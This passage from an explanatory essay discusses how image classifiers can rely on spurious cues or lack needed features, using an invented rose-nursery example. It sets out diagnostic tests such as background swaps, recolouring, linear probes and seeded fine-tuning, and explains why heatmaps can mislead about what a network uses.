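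The invented nursery fits neither description exactly. Because its backgrounds match in only 90% of the photographs, a rule based on colour would do better even on the usual test, so a classifier that scores 90% has failed to find the best available rule.

### Whether the general model has failed

If the nursery's classifier fails because the pretrained network records almost nothing about petal colour, it is not clear that the network has failed too.

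One view is that the network met its task. It learnt to recognise roses among dogs and cars, and ignoring their colour helps with that, much as ignoring an object's position does. D'Amour and colleagues use the term *contract* for an explicit statement of how a model should behave that a suitable test could prove false. The usual accuracy test supports only a narrow contract about average performance on more images from the same source. The nursery has changed both the images and the question. Only the nursery knows about the wall and the hedge, so on this view it has to write the new contract and run the tests.

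On the other view, a company that presents a network as a general-purpose starting point invites people to use it for tasks that its own labels do not cover. The company knows whether it used colour jitter, but the nursery may receive only a frozen network or an online service, with no way to restore the colour information. Preserving colour need not add much to training, as Lee and colleagues showed with their extra task.

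Readers can also take a published score as evidence of a broader ability than it measures. Geirhos and colleagues warn against confusing performance on a dataset with the ability the dataset is meant to represent. A near-perfect score on the Oxford flowers is good evidence of how well a network distinguishes those 102 kinds, but a nursery might reasonably take it to mean that the network is good at telling flowers apart in general.

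It is hard to decide how much of this detail a general model should be required to keep. A network that keeps every visible difference will also keep the stain, camera and logo cues that misled other classifiers in the table. Geirhos and colleagues regard some invariance as useful and call it excessive when it removes features that people would rely on. Discarding petal colour is probably excessive by that standard, but a provider cannot test every feature that some user might need.

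I think the general model is at fault only if its provider promised that its features would preserve differences of this kind, or gave users good reason to assume they would. A provider could state which changes the network was trained to ignore and publish probe results for basic properties such as hue. If the nursery skipped its own test despite these disclosures, it would be mostly at fault. Much of the fault would be the provider's if it called the network general-purpose and disclosed none of this.

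Even with disclosure, users would still need to run their own tests. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights. The networks' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. A clinic with such a camera could therefore get a better or worse classifier than the one the provider tested, even if both were trained the same way.

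### Weak classifiers and wrong cues

Some classifiers make mistakes without relying on a misleading cue. Chen, Weissl and Stocco write that when a classifier performs poorly, for example at telling apart many similar dog breeds, its errors often come from *underfitting* or from confusion between classes. An underfitted classifier has not learnt the training task well, so it makes many errors even on the training photographs. They argue that searching for spurious features is less informative when a classifier performs poorly.

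This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They did not run their search for spurious features on the dog photographs, because the general vision-language model they used to judge relevance was not reliable enough for breeds. Their classifier was also fairly accurate, at 87.9% on 78 breeds.

The two problems produce different patterns of error. Suppose half the nursery's roses of each variety have the unusual background, and two classifiers each label 70% of all the roses correctly.

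| Classifier | Usual background | Unusual background | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the background | 95% | 45% | 70% |

(The figures are invented.) The weak classifier may need more photographs, longer training or better features. Balancing the backgrounds, which the other classifier needs, would do little for it. A classifier can also have both problems, and a gap between the groups can have a cause other than reliance on the background, such as the hedge hiding some of the petals.

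A missing feature can produce either pattern, depending on whether the photographs contain a substitute such as the wall. A low score with evenly spread errors therefore does not prove that the representation is sound.

A classifier can also be highly accurate while relying on wrong cues. Chen, Weissl and Stocco tested two networks that detect glasses in portraits, with 99.70% and 99.17% accuracy. They generated faces, changed one feature at a time and recorded which changes strongly affected the answer. In the first network, 65% of the influential features were relevant to the task, compared with 41% in the second. The irrelevant ones included eyebrow height and lighting. These shares depend on which features the image generator can vary and which ones a vision-language model classed as relevant.

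### A sequence of tests

The nursery can begin with the tests that need no further training. It should run them on photographs it has not used for training, including photographs of all four pairings of variety and background.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each pairing | Low in all groups | Weak classifier, perhaps with a missing feature |
| | Low only with unusual backgrounds | Reliance on the background |
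| Swap the background, keep the rose | Answer changes | The classifier uses the background |
| Recolour the petals, keep the rest | Answer stays the same | Colour is missing or underused |
| Linear probe, trained on balanced backgrounds | Separates new roses | Colour is present, so a new final layer may be enough |
| | Does not separate them | Colour is missing, very weak or hard to read |
| Fine-tuning on balanced backgrounds | Works where the probe failed | The photographs show the difference, and the network can learn it |
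| | Fails as well | Too few photographs, unsuitable training, or no visible difference |

Swapping the background or recolouring the petals gives better evidence of what the classifier uses than comparing groups of different photographs, because the rest of the photograph stays the same. But editing can leave unnatural edges or colours. As a control, the nursery could replace one brick wall with another, or turn red petals a slightly different red, to check that these flaws alone don't change the classifier's answer.

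The probe needs a similar check. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often reach high accuracy on a concept while relying heavily on features that merely occur alongside it. Balanced backgrounds remove only one such feature. If the nursery photographed its red roses in the evening, a probe could use the light instead of the petals. Recolouring the petals in the probe's test photographs would expose this. If the probe fails, probing an earlier layer can show whether the network recorded the colour at first and lost it later.

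If fine-tuning succeeds where a probe failed, the useful features may have come entirely from the fine-tuning, so the success doesn't show what the original representation contained. It does show that the nursery should do more than train a new final layer. D'Amour and colleagues' results also suggest repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds and testing each network on each group separately, since networks with the same average performance may have learnt different rules.

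Balancing becomes difficult when there are several misleading cues. If the nursery took 90% of its 50 pictures of red roses in front of a hedge with the same phone, only five came from another camera. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does not require anyone to name the cues beforehand. An image generator alters a photograph until the classifier changes its answer, and a person or another model checks whether the feature that defines the label has changed. If the generator turned the wall into a hedge and left the petals red, the new picture would go into the training set with its original label. On five image collections, including tissue slides from several hospitals, the researchers report better results than with a retrained final layer.

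### What heatmaps leave out

A heatmap seems to offer a quicker diagnosis, since it marks the parts of a photograph that contributed most to an answer. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the pixels' shares add up approximately to the score $s$:

$$s(x) = \sum_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the share of pixel $i$. A feature that the network does not record contributes nothing to the score, so there is no share of it to display.

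Suppose a network ignores petal colour and gives a photograph a score of 6 for the red variety, with 4 coming from the petals and 2 from the wall. Turning the petals yellow in the photograph changes none of these numbers. The petals are bright on both heatmaps because the network uses their outline. A grower who looked at either heatmap would see that the classifier responds to the flower and might conclude that it uses the colour. The fault is visible only when the two scores are compared, because they should differ and don't.

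Bender and colleagues also note, in general terms, that such methods cannot highlight the absence of a feature and can miss a network's sensitivity to colour.

Heatmaps can also mark a cue that a network has not learnt to use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The networks trained on the first version did learn to use the watermark, as their AUROC fell from 0.92 on similar photographs to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each scored 0.89 on both.

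Five heatmap methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods marked that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been associated with one of the animals in training. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network.

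Clark and colleagues ignored whether a region counted for or against a class, which may have hidden some differences between the networks. Even so, a bright watermark on a heatmap is weak evidence that a network has learnt to depend on it. The truck experiment avoids this weakness because Kauffmann and colleagues also inserted the logo and measured the loss of accuracy. The claim that leaf colour misled the succulent classifier rests partly on heatmaps, and recolouring the leaves in the same photographs would test it directly.
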